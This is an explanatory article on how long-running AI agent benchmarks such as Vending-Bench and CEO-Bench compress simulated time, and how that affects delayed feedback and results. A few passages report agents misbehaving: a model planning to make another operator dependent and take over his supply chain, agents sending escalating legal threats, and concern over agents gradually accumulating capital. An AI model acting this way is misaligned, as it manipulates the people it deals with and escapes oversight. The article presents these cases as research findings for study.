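# Compressed simulated time in long-running AI agent environments

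## What long-running agent environments are and why their clocks are sped up

A long-running agent environment is a test world in which an AI system acts on its own for days, months or years while researchers record what it does. Some run in real time, while others use a simulated calendar that a program can advance at any speed, so that months of business or social life fit into hours of computing.

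Vending-Bench 2 is a typical case, built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and handles refund demands. Some suppliers are adversarial, and some deliveries arrive late or never. The model's score is the money it holds at the end.

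A simulated year takes much less than a year to run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the first version of the benchmark, reported that most runs took five to ten hours of continuous computing. The longest run reached day 222 of the simulated calendar, and many earlier models broke down long before then. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview with the two founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund said that newer models survive the full year every time.

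### The agent, its memory and its clocks

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one such loop, from a project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue goals together in a group chat. The program sends the model a prompt describing its situation and available tools, along with the model's own notes and the latest events. The model replies with a choice of tool, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to another agent. The program carries out the choice, puts the result into a new prompt and sends that to the model. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

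The model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. It loses anything older unless the agent wrote it down. In the first Vending-Bench, the model saw the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history and could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The AI Village program encourages each agent to write notes every 40 actions, and the agent then starts afresh with those notes. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which a model runs a software startup for 500 simulated days, wipes the action history at the start of every simulated week and leaves the agent only its instructions and a memory file that it can edit.

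The agent therefore works through a simulated year in many short readings, using notes to carry information from one to the next. Information can still be lost. Binksmith reports that an agent in the village will sometimes forget that it has a Twitter account and never post again.

An episode is one run from start to reset. Wall-clock time is the real time a run takes, and simulated time is the time that passes inside the environment. The compression ratio is simulated time divided by wall-clock time. The 222-day run of Vending-Bench covered 5,328 simulated hours, so if it took five to ten real hours, as most runs did, its ratio was between about 530 and 1,070. Backlund and Petersson also had a person use the same controls, who covered 67 simulated days in five hours, a ratio of about 320. Fast computing therefore explains only part of the compression, and much of it seems to come from skipping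 the hours in which nobody has anything to decide.

Researchers can also measure a run by its decision count, the number of messages or tool calls the agent has made. This third clock does not follow the calendar, so a run's simulated length is a rather poor guide to how much the agent had to decide. Slides from a conference talk by Petersson (2026) list 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2, against 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. That is five or six turns per simulated day. *YC-Bench*, another simulated startup, also covers one year, but in hundreds of turns.

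### Why researchers compress time

Running agents in real time is slow and expensive. The AI Village runs for four hours each weekday, and Binksmith puts its cost at around $10,000 a month. At that rate, a single year-long run costs about $120,000. Chen and colleagues list $265 in model-usage fees for the best 500-day run of Claude Fable 5, and $348 for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest figure they give. The comparison is loose because the village has more than 15 agents, each with its own computer, but the gap is large enough to remain even after a substantial adjustment.

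Compressing time removes the waiting but doesn't reduce the computing each decision takes. Most runs of the first Vending-Bench used around 25 million tokens, and Backlund told Latent Space that rerunning the strongest models after every change to the benchmark would be very expensive.

Repetition is probably the better argument for a simulated clock, because a real deployment happens only once. Andon Labs put a Gemini model in charge of a real café in Stockholm and replaced it with a GPT model after a few months. The café seemed to do better after the change, but Gemini had managed the opening period, when newspaper coverage brought in unusual demand, and there was no second café where GPT went first. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) calls this the "N equals one" problem, because an observer can't tell from a single history how often the same thing would happen again.

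Simulated runs suggest this is a serious worry. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times through the same startup with the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. Its best run ended with $11.3 million, and the other two went bankrupt around day 190. Judging the model from only one of those runs could have made it look either very good or very bad at management. Results on the first Vending-Bench varied similarly, though the sums were smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and its worst run ended at $476, below the $500 it started with. Three or five runs is still a small sample, so rankings based on so few deserve some caution.

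Models also go out of date before a long real-time run can finish. Backlund and Petersson tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in February 2025, and by the following year Chen and colleagues were testing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first pair had been tested for a year in real time, newer models would have overtaken them before the run ended. The AI Village adds new leading models as they appear, which keeps it current but changes the population while researchers are observing it. Some agents also leave because the companies that made their models shut those models down.

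The last reason is training. In reinforcement learning, a program runs a model through many episodes, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reward is counted over the whole episode, so if each episode took a real year, a developer would wait a year for the first score and another year to learn whether the adjustment had helped. A simulator that finishes in hours, with many copies running side by side, makes such training practical. There is some sign that developers train models for business skills. Petersson says that Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 described removing a part of training meant to develop them, and he links the model's weaker Vending-Bench results to that change.

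Training on an environment built as a warning system may advance the capability it is meant to detect. Backlund and Petersson acknowledged that researchers who optimise their systems for such a test could have this effect. They judged the risk worth taking because they thought that without reliable tests nobody would be ready when the capability arrived.

### Failures that need a long span

Long runs are of interest for both commercial and safety reasons. Anthropic, which later hosted a real vending machine run by its own model, points out that the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human help. Long runs also matter for safety because they can reveal failures that a test of a few minutes would probably miss.

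Long-running environments can test whether an agent is able to accumulate resources gradually. Many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital, and Backlund and Petersson say that Vending-Bench measures this ability. A vending machine with $500 in starting cash is harmless, but a long run can show whether an agent can repeatedly turn a little money into more and reinvest it, which a short test cannot.

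Another is drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals, norms or habits that nobody told it to make. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that small biases in tool use, communication style or risk tolerance can compound over weeks into very different conduct. The researchers built a simulated town where AI agents vote and make rules, and ran five copies of it for 15 real days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The worlds ended very differently, but the differences were already visible within the first week, which counts somewhat against the view that only very long runs are informative. The result is also not quite evidence of drift, since the early differences may simply reflect differences between the models from the start.

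A third worry is misconduct that benefits the agent only later. An agent that lies to a supplier about a rival's price gains at once, and a short test can catch the lie. Petersson quotes a different kind of plan from a simulated run of Claude Fable, in which the model saw a chance to profit while making another operator dependent on it and taking control of his supply chain. The larger gains from such a plan come only after the operator has become dependent, so a test that stopped after 20 messages might record only a friendly business offer.

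Researchers who want to study failures like these before they occur at full scale can build a "model organism". The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to study. In AI safety, it means a model, or a set-up around a model, built to show a suspected failure on a small scale so that researchers can look for its causes and test remedies. They may deliberately train the failure into the model, or they may leave the model alone and build surroundings in which misconduct is profitable. Andon Labs now does something close to the second. Its designers never ask for collusion or fraud, but they create an incentive for it and observe what the agent does.

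The founders of Andon Labs did not design Vending-Bench to elicit misconduct, and began to think about misconduct only after Claude Opus 4.6 behaved badly in the simulation. A failure that appears without prompting is better evidence about a model than one that researchers trained into it, but it does not show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. Good behaviour in the simulation may also not carry over to a position with real power, because an agent with a few hundred dollars and a vending machine has little to gain from a bold scheme.

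### Seven environments compared

Two older environments became models for simulations of social life. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a small virtual town called Smallville for two days of game time. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations and arrived together at the right time. *Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, used the video game Minecraft. One set of runs placed 50 agents in a shared world for 12 in-game days, and other runs used between 10 and more than 1,000 agents.

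The table sets these beside the environments already described. A dash leaves a figure open.

| Environment | Agents | Simulated span | Wall-clock span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 25 | 2 days | — |
| Project Sid | 50 | 12 in-game days | Over 4 hours |
| Vending-Bench | 1, plus a helper agent for physical tasks | Up to 222 days | 5–10 hours for most runs |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 | 365 days | Unreported |
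| CEO-Bench | 1 | 500 days | Unreported |
| Emergence World | Five parallel populations | Same as wall-clock | 15 days |
| AI Village | 4 at first, later more than 15 | Same as wall-clock | Weekdays since 1 April 2025, most recently 4 hours a day |

All the environments that simulate long spans have a single main agent. Among group environments, Project Sid has a compression ratio of roughly 70, well below that of Vending-Bench, and the two most recent have no compression. The number of agents may partly explain this, but contact with the outside world looks more important. Agents in Emergence World read live weather and news, and those in the AI Village use the real internet and exchange email with real people. Altera designed its agents to respond to human players without delay. Developers can't speed up live data or real people. Vending-Bench avoids this problem by simulating suppliers'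 replies and customers' purchases, and CEO-Bench simulates an entire market.

Two of the three long business simulations have no published running time. Readers can learn how many simulated days an agent lasted and how much money it made, but not whether the run took an afternoon or a week. This hardly matters for comparing scores, but it matters more for anyone who wants to treat a simulated year as evidence about a real one. Using the results that way raises three questions.

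The first question is about delay. If a delivery or a loss of customers comes three simulated weeks after the decision that caused it, but only a few messages later in the agent's history, has the agent had to cope with waiting? The second is about accumulation, or whether money, advantage and mistakes build up over a compressed year as they would over a real one. The third is about drift, or whether an agent's behaviour changes with the simulated date, the hours of computing or the number of decisions it has made.

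## How simulated time is made to run fast

In the first Vending-Bench, only the agent's own actions moved the simulated calendar forward. Each tool call added a set amount of time, and one tool jumped to the next morning. How long the computer had been running did not affect the date.

### Three clocks that come apart

Wall-clock time depends on computing speed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, split it into the time a model spends generating text and the time its tools spend running, added up over every step of a run:

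wall-clock time = total generation time + total tool time

The calendar in Vending-Bench follows a different sum:

simulated time = total of the fixed charges for tool calls + total of the skipped hours

The two sums share no terms, so a model that writes twice as fast finishes sooner without changing the simulated date. The decision count rises by one with each step, however much the step adds to either sum.

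The number of messages per simulated day can vary widely between runs. Backlund and Petersson report a run by OpenAI's o3-mini that reached day 222 within 2,000 messages, or about nine messages per simulated day. The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered about 18 days in 1,076 messages, or about 60 per day. In another o3-mini run, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Since only working tool calls advance the calendar, the simulated date presumably did not change during that time.

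### Five ways to speed up the calendar

The simplest technique is to skip the hours when the agent has nothing to do. Vending-Bench does this with a tool called "wait for next day". Agents Research Environments, a platform from Meta for building simulated worlds, gives finer control over what is skipped. According to *ARE* (2025), the simulation normally runs in real time, but when the agent calls a tool to wait for a set period or until something happens, the program jumps through a queue of scheduled events. A scenario that would take hours can then finish in minutes.

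An agent that can skip ahead to the next day may do so repeatedly. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee from Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day, apparently because an idle day no longer cost anything.

A designer can also add a fixed amount of simulated time for each action. Checking a bank balance takes a computer a fraction of a second, but the program can move the simulated clock forward five minutes, roughly what a person might need. The amount of time added can affect which model does best. Ma and colleagues gave models a time budget in text adventure games and added a delay to every action. Without delays, a model with 8 billion parameters beat larger ones with 14 and 32 billion in one game, because it wrote faster and made more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number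 of moves, and the largest model did best in all four games.

A third technique is the frozen clock, which stops simulated time while the model is thinking. Freezing doesn't advance the calendar by itself, but it makes high compression workable. If a simulator ran steadily at 1,000 times real speed, a model that thought for 30 seconds would lose more than eight simulated hours, which is most of the working day. With a frozen clock, the program can skip ahead between decisions without the agent missing its chance to act.

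CEO-Bench saves time by advancing the company a week at a time. The agent can take as many turns as it likes before calling the function that starts the next week, and the 500-day run needs only about 72 of these calls. Chen and colleagues still simulate each day within the week, including new customers, product usage, payments and possible outages. The agent can't respond until the week is over, so if the servers become overloaded on the second day, it has to wait to buy more capacity.

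The last technique is to replace slow people with simulated ones. A real wholesaler may take days to answer an email, but a language model can write the answer in seconds, and the simulator can deliver it on whatever simulated date the designer chooses. CEO-Bench does this with business customers, whose replies to an offer arrive after random simulated delays.

### One day in the original Vending-Bench

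The first Vending-Bench uses all of these techniques except coarse steps. The agent starts with $500 and a machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. Each morning it receives a notice of what customers bought and whether any email has arrived.

The main agent might check its balance, read its messages and search the web for products. Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. A simulated day can hold 288 of the shortest calls but only four of the longest. The main agent can't operate the vending machine directly, so it instructs a helper agent to restock it, collect the cash or change prices.

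To place an order, the agent emails a wholesaler with the products, quantities, delivery address and an account to charge. The reply comes only after the date changes, when the program looks up real information about the wholesaler through the search service Perplexity and GPT-4o uses it to write a realistic answer. The goods arrive a few simulated days later, followed by an email saying they are in stock. Many of the worst runs began when a model misjudged this arrival.

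Customers exist only as a calculation that the program runs once a day. For each product, GPT-4o supplies three numbers, which the program stores and reuses: a reference price, the base sales at that price, and the price elasticity, meaning how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Backlund and Petersson describe the steps in words, and the simplest formula that fits their description is:

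expected sales = base sales × price factor × weekday factor × month factor × weather factor × variety factor

price factor = 1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price

The variety factor rewards a good range of products and can cut sales by up to half if the range is too wide. The program then adds random noise, rounds the result and limits it to the stock in the machine.

In an invented example, a drink has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, 20% above the reference price, the price factor is 0.7 and expected sales fall to seven. A sunny Saturday that raises demand by 30% would bring them back to about nine. If the machine holds only six cans, it sells six, and the agent may not realise that it could have sold more.

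The agent also pays a $2 daily fee for its location, and the run ends if it can't pay ten days in a row. The starting money covers 250 days of fees, so an agent that only waited would last about 260 simulated days.

### Fixing the messages or fixing the year

That figure matters because, in the first version, a run ended after 2,000 messages, whatever the simulated date, unless the agent went bankrupt first. An agent that used many messages each day therefore got through fewer simulated days than one that skipped ahead.

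The record of 222 days is therefore a poor measure of endurance, because an idle agent could have reached a later day. Backlund and Petersson found that o3-mini sometimes just waited for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers, and its net worth levelled off and then fell. The message cap also made scores harder to compare, since a model that got through more days had more time to make sales but also more fees to pay.

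The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, instead gives every model one simulated year, unless it fails to pay the fee for more than ten consecutive days. The starting balance and the fee are unchanged, so an agent that only waits will now go bankrupt before the year ends. The email inbox still refreshes overnight. The developers also added proper note-taking and reminder tools, and suppliers can now go out of business during a run.

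Scoring also changed. The first version counted cash, money still inside the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. The second counts only the bank balance at the end of the year, so stock left over on the last day adds nothing to the score. The agent learns this from its instructions at the start.

The simulated year is fixed, but the number of messages per run varies. Andon Labs reports between 3,000 and 6,000, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. Petersson's figure of 2,000 turns may be compatible with this, because the first version's logs number both the messages sent to the model and its replies, so one turn could include two or more messages.

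A designer who fixes one clock lets another vary. If two models both complete the simulated year, one may have acted twice as often as the other. There is some evidence that this affects results. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside two commercial coding programs, Claude Code and Codex, and inside a simple program of their own. In the commercial programs, the models took far fewer turns per simulated day and made less money. But those programs also come with instructions written for software engineering, which may have changed the models' decisions in other ways.

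### How large the compression is

The ratio of roughly 500 to 1,000 for the longest run of the first Vending-Bench is estimated from two published figures, because Backlund and Petersson don't state a ratio.

Most runs were probably less compressed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales after 102 simulated days on average, about 82% of the way through its runs, which suggests a typical run lasted about 120 simulated days. If each run took 5 to 10 real hours, the ratio would be about 300 to 600. The human player's ratio of about 320 is in that range.

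The ratio is also an average. Simulated time stops while the model is writing, which makes the ratio zero, and many hours pass in an instant when the agent skips to the next morning. A run that averages 500 times real speed is therefore a series of pauses and jumps, and the agent never sees events happen at that speed.

Newer models may compress time less than older ones because they generate more reasoning text. Andon Labs puts the output of a Vending-Bench 2 run at 60 to 100 million tokens. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, generating them one after another would take about 7 to 12 days, so the simulated year would pass only 30 to 50 times faster than real time. This is a rough estimate at best, because models differ widely in speed, but it suggests that simulating a full year may now take longer than the "hours of computing" familiar from early 2025.

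### When the world moves on while the agent thinks

Unlike a real manager, an agent with a frozen clock has unlimited time to think before anything else happens. Researchers have begun to measure how much this helps.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the two designs. In a synchronous environment, the program requests an action from the model and waits until it arrives before updating the world. In a real-time environment, the program waits for a fixed interval and checks whether an action is ready. If one is, the program applies it; otherwise, it records that the agent did nothing and updates the world anyway. If the interval is long enough for the model always to finish, the real-time environment becomes synchronous.

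The interval can also be measured in tokens, as in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The time a model needs to write an answer grows almost in proportion to the answer's length, so counting tokens approximates time while keeping results independent of the hardware. The games advanced one step after a set number of tokens, from 4,000 at the fastest setting to 32,000 at the slowest. If the agent hadn't answered by then, the game used a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest setting but 0.05 at the fastest, because it was carrying out plans for a situation that no longer existed. A second design, in which a fast model acted while drawing on a slower model's unfinished reasoning, dropped less, from 0.90 to 0.58.

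Those results come from DeepSeek models of 2025, but a much stronger model has the same weakness. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, and ran each at several speeds. The pass rates for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort were:

| Speed of the game | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Live | 9% |
| Slowed 4 times | 17% |
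| Slowed 16 times | 48% |
| Slowed 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

The games were the same whether paused or live, so most of the failures in live play came from slowness rather than lack of skill. More reasoning raised the pass rate from 58% to 75% when the game was paused, but only from 8% to 9% when it was live. Pausing the game can therefore make a slow, careful model look much better than a quick one, even when the two would do about equally badly in real time. When Astra was allowed to write code, it wrote small programs that monitored the screen and clicked for it, and its live pass rate rose to 31%.

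Some of the weakness seems to come from training. Schneider and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on two simple arcade games, Frogger and Snake, with the clock frozen. It lost at least 97% of its reward when the same games ran under heavy time pressure. In one of the games, training on real-time play raised the score at the highest pressure from 0.02 to 0.55, and further changes raised it to 0.85. It is uncertain how far these results extend to large models running businesses.

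During a task, the clock on Meta's platform keeps running while the model thinks. It stops only between tasks, when the program is waiting for the user's next instruction. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform for a benchmark of assistant tasks in simulated phone apps. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who is going to order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

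On the benchmark's time-sensitive tasks, a model's thinking used up simulated time in the default mode but not in the "instant" mode. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the strongest model on the benchmark overall, scored 0% in the default mode and 34.4% in the instant mode, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.1% and 26.7%. The ranking on these tasks therefore depended heavily on whether thinking used simulated time.

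Gaia2 pauses the simulation while a model is answering, then moves the clock forward by a matching amount. This keeps the timing realistic without penalising a model for a server outage. Vending-Bench could in principle do the same, but it would probably make little difference, because suppliers answer overnight and the model uses little time per simulated day. Ten hours of computing spread over 222 simulated days is less than three minutes per day. Even the slower estimate for Vending-Bench 2, 12 days of writing for a simulated year, comes to under 50 minutes per day.

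Freezing the clock while the model thinks hides the effect of its thinking time, which depends on how long the model thinks compared with how quickly the world changes. The effect is large in a game that changes every second, moderate in a task with a three-minute deadline, and small in a business that runs from day to day. The frozen clock is therefore probably not the main reason to doubt a simulated year of running a business. Skipped waiting and simulated people are more serious concerns.

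### Language models as stand-ins for the world

A simulated supplier has to write believable emails, remember what it agreed to, and exchange money and goods accordingly. Language models are good at writing the emails but surprisingly unreliable at keeping track of agreements and carrying them out.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 examples from 167 simulated environments, such as a fund management system. Each example gave a model the complete current state of the environment, an action, and the code that carries out the action. The model had to predict the reply the agent would see and every change to the stored data. The researchers then compared its predictions with the results of running the code.

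When the action changed nothing, all seven models gave the correct final state in 99% to 100% of cases. When it did change something, they were right only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of changes grew. The models got 36% to 72% of cases right with one change, and none did better than 4% with five. They often recorded an action's main effect but missed its side effects, and in the harder cases many reported no change at all.

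The errors can be hard to notice. In cases with at least three changes, between 50% and 64% of the wrong final states from four of the models came with an exactly correct reply. An agent would read a confirmation that its order had gone through, but the stored data would no longer match that confirmation. In a long run, later events would build on the wrong data.

These percentages have limitations. The main tests used models with their reasoning turned off and counted an answer as wrong if any field was wrong, even though some fields were impossible to predict, such as a timestamp that the program reads from a clock when it runs. Some of the groups were also very small. But the test made the task easier by giving the models the correct state before every action. A simulator that had to work out the state from a long conversation would have more chances to make mistakes.

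The original Vending-Bench avoids much of this danger by limiting what language models do. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails and supplies the three demand figures for each product, but a formula calculates the sales. The negotiations are the weak point because the terms are settled in free text. Chen and colleagues argue that a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. An agent could then make money by learning how to talk to the simulator, which would show little about how well it could run a company.

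CEO-Bench therefore decides almost everything by explicit rules. A simulated customer subscribes only if the product's quality is high enough for its price, however persuasive the agent is. These rules make cause and effect more dependable but limit what the simulation can represent. Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge a model's ideas for changing a product, so they reduced the product to a single measure of quality.

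## Delayed feedback: what happens to waiting when time is compressed

When an agent in the first Vending-Bench orders a crate of drinks, it pays straight away and the goods arrive a few simulated days later. The agent may make dozens of tool calls before then, or it may skip ahead three times and find the crate in its storeroom. The same delay in simulated days can therefore take many agent actions or only a few.

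### One delay on three clocks

Delayed feedback is a consequence that reaches the agent some time after the action that caused it. The crate might take three simulated days to arrive. At 300 to 600 times real speed, which was probably typical of the first Vending-Bench, those three days pass in about 7 to 14 minutes of real time. The number of decisions the agent makes during the delay depends on the agent as much as on the environment.

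The number of decisions an agent makes during the same simulated delay can vary widely. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, and the platform held the revenue from each shipped order for nine days. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns on average, or about 11 turns every nine days. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns, or about 65 every nine days.

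Late feedback is different from noisy feedback, which is a poor guide to whether a decision was good. A shop's daily takings arrive promptly but are noisy, since a bad day may only mean rain, whereas an invoice due in 30 days is late but exact. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate obstacles in running a business and adds that late results rarely show which earlier decision was responsible.

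Sparse reward is different again. The score counts only a few events, however much the agent can observe in between. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulates a year of running an online shop and scores only the net assets at the end. The agent sees sales, refunds and reviews all year, so its feedback is frequent even though its reward is as sparse as possible.

### Counting the wait in decisions

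If a consequence takes D simulated days to arrive and the agent makes r decisions per day, the delay in decisions is:

n = rD

This number matters in reinforcement learning because many learners discount the future. They multiply the value of a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every decision that lies between them and the reward. A reward n decisions away then has this weight:

weight = γ^n = γ^(rD)

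The table applies the formula to a three-day delivery with γ = 0.99.

| Decisions per simulated day | Decisions before the delivery | Weight of the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.002 |

An agent that only skips from morning to morning makes one decision per day. The figures of 8 and 16 match the number of messages per day in Vending-Bench 2, if each message counts as one decision. An agent would make 200 decisions per day if it acted every 72 seconds for four hours, the length of a working day in the AI Village.

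The delivery is worth the same amount of money in every row. A learner that acts 200 times a day would give it almost no weight, so it would have little reason to place the order. Discounting by decision also rewards skipping ahead, because the delivery is discounted less if the agent makes fewer decisions while it waits.

Discounting by elapsed time avoids both problems. Researchers use the term semi-Markov decision process for a model of decision-making in which actions can take different amounts of time. If Γ is the discount for one simulated day, and the actions before the delivery take τ₁, τ₂ and so on, measured in days, the weight is:

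weight = Γ^(τ₁ + τ₂ + …) = Γ^D

With a daily discount factor of Γ = 0.9, a three-day delivery has a weight of 0.73, whether the agent makes three decisions or 600 during the wait. A developer who wants to keep a discount per decision can get the same result by setting γ = Γ^(1/r), where r is the number of decisions per day. This makes γ about 0.987 at 8 decisions per day and 0.9995 at 200.

Developers who train agents on video games face the same issue. Atari games run at about 60 frames per second, and with frame skipping, a common technique, the learner chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 decisions. That is a little over one second if the learner acts on every frame, and 4.6 seconds if it acts on every fourth. Frame skipping reduces computation, but it also makes the learner account for rewards four times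 further ahead in game time unless the developer adjusts γ.

Very short steps can also make it harder to learn which action is better, a problem that comes up in work on time discretization (how finely to divide time into steps). If each decision lasts only a moment, a bad one does little harm because the learner can reverse it at the next step. The difference in value between good and bad actions therefore shrinks with the length of the step, but the noise in the learner's estimates may not.

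The formula is only an illustration for language models, because developers can train them without a discount by giving each finished episode a single score. A model's parameters also usually stay fixed during a benchmark run, so it is not learning in this sense. Whether it acts as though it discounted the future depends on its goals.

The decision count still matters because it affects how much text separates an action from its result. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context window took an average of 51 simulated days to fill, so a three-day-old order was usually still in view. An agent that made 600 decisions during the wait and restarted with its notes every 40 actions, as agents in the AI Village do, would restart 15 times before the delivery. It would know about the order only if it had written the order down each time. Compression can make delayed feedback much easier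 to handle by skipping quiet hours.

### Mistaking an expected date for an arrival

Even a short delay caused trouble for the models of early 2025. After placing an order, an agent in Vending-Bench received an email with an expected arrival date. Backlund and Petersson found that agents treated the goods as delivered once that date came, even though an agent's day began in the morning and the goods could arrive later that day. When the agent told its helper to restock the machine, the helper reported errors because the goods weren't there. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later or waiting for the email that confirmed delivery.

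Several models instead acted on a false explanation. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it had closed the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of taking the money without sending anything. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening the deadlines in its legal threats from 30 days to one second.

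Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure around message 245 and did little useful work for more than 800 messages. It had already seen the delivery email but had not connected it to its failed attempt to restock. It eventually noticed that the email was dated after that attempt, tried again, succeeded and made some sales.

In these failures, the agents treated an order's expected arrival as if they had seen it arrive, and most of them didn't check again. The length of the delay had little to do with it, since the expected and actual arrivals were only hours apart and the order was probably still in the agent's context window. The design of the clock may have contributed, because each simulated day began after the date had changed but possibly before the goods had come. A shopkeeper who made the same mistake would see the boxes arrive that afternoon without having to ask.

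Newer models get through the full simulated year, so this mistake is probably rare now. Later benchmarks have longer delays and consequences that are harder to see.

### Paying now and earning later

In E-Commerce Bench, a delay can bankrupt a profitable business. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan and pays for stock in full as soon as it agrees on a price. When it ships an order, the revenue goes into escrow, an account that the platform controls. Nine days later, the platform moves the money to the agent's wallet. The agent must then withdraw it to its bank account before using it to pay bills. Fan and colleagues follow one order of 40 accessories, which costs 2,447 yuan upfront and brings in its first cash on day 16. The run ends if the bank balance is negative for ten days in a row.

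Across 90 runs, no agent had cash in its wallet before day 15. Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their revenue had settled. The other three did so well that GPT-5.5 still had the third-highest average of the 18 models. It could evidently run a profitable shop, but in two runs it spent money it needed for the first few weeks.

Some agents kept waiting after the money had arrived. Bank balances were negative on 177 mornings across 17 runs. On 66 of those mornings, the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, so the agent only needed to make a withdrawal.

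GPT-5.5 handled a similar cash shortage better in Business Arena, where models run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. In one run it had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its purchasing program, sold slow-moving products cheaply, paused advertising and raised the prices of other products to cover their costs. Pan and colleagues chose this run as an example of recovery, so it shows that the model can recover but not how often.

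CEO-Bench has longer delays and hides more of what is happening. The agent's software startup begins with $1 million and no customers. Advertising, product development and computing capacity cost money immediately, while customers pay on monthly billing dates and research projects take an unpredictable time to finish. The agent never sees how satisfied its customers are. Chen and colleagues calculate each customer's satisfaction in two steps:

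today's satisfaction = quality the customer experiences − quality the customer expects at that price

stored satisfaction = λ × yesterday's stored satisfaction + (1 − λ) × today's satisfaction

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly opinions change. If it were 0.9, a sudden fall in quality would take about a week to have half its eventual effect. Unhappy customers ask for more support, complain on simulated social media and damage the company's reputation, so new customers arrive more slowly. Customers decide whether to cancel when their next bill is due. An agent that cuts spending on quality just after a customer's billing date saves money at once but may not lose that customer for another month.

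Only three of the 16 models finished above $1 million in their best run:

| Model or strategy | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | — |

Other models were safer but made no profit. Qwen 3.7 Max survived all three of its runs, and the best ended with about $365,000.

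The rule-based baseline is a simple program without a language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates its spending on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It hardly responds to feedback, yet it beat every model, which may suggest that the models are poor at learning from delayed consequences.

But the comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried different settings of the program in the simulator and reported the best one. Each trial's final score included all the delayed effects of its settings, so they picked the best settings using information that a model running the company for the first time could not have.

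Forecasts offer more direct evidence about delay. Chen and colleagues asked each agent every week to predict its cash balance four weeks later, which requires accounting for bills and payments still to come. Early in the run, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. This is consistent with the idea that anticipating delayed effects helps, but a comparison of five models can't establish it. A company heading for bankruptcy may also be harder to forecast.

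The stronger models could learn a good deal from late evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 could not observe customer loyalty directly, but it could infer something about it from cancellations. On day 231 of its best run, it wrote a program that grouped customers by plan and by when they had joined, then measured the share of each group that had cancelled when their bills came due, which ranged from about 3% to 100%. The model used these rates to estimate the following week's income.

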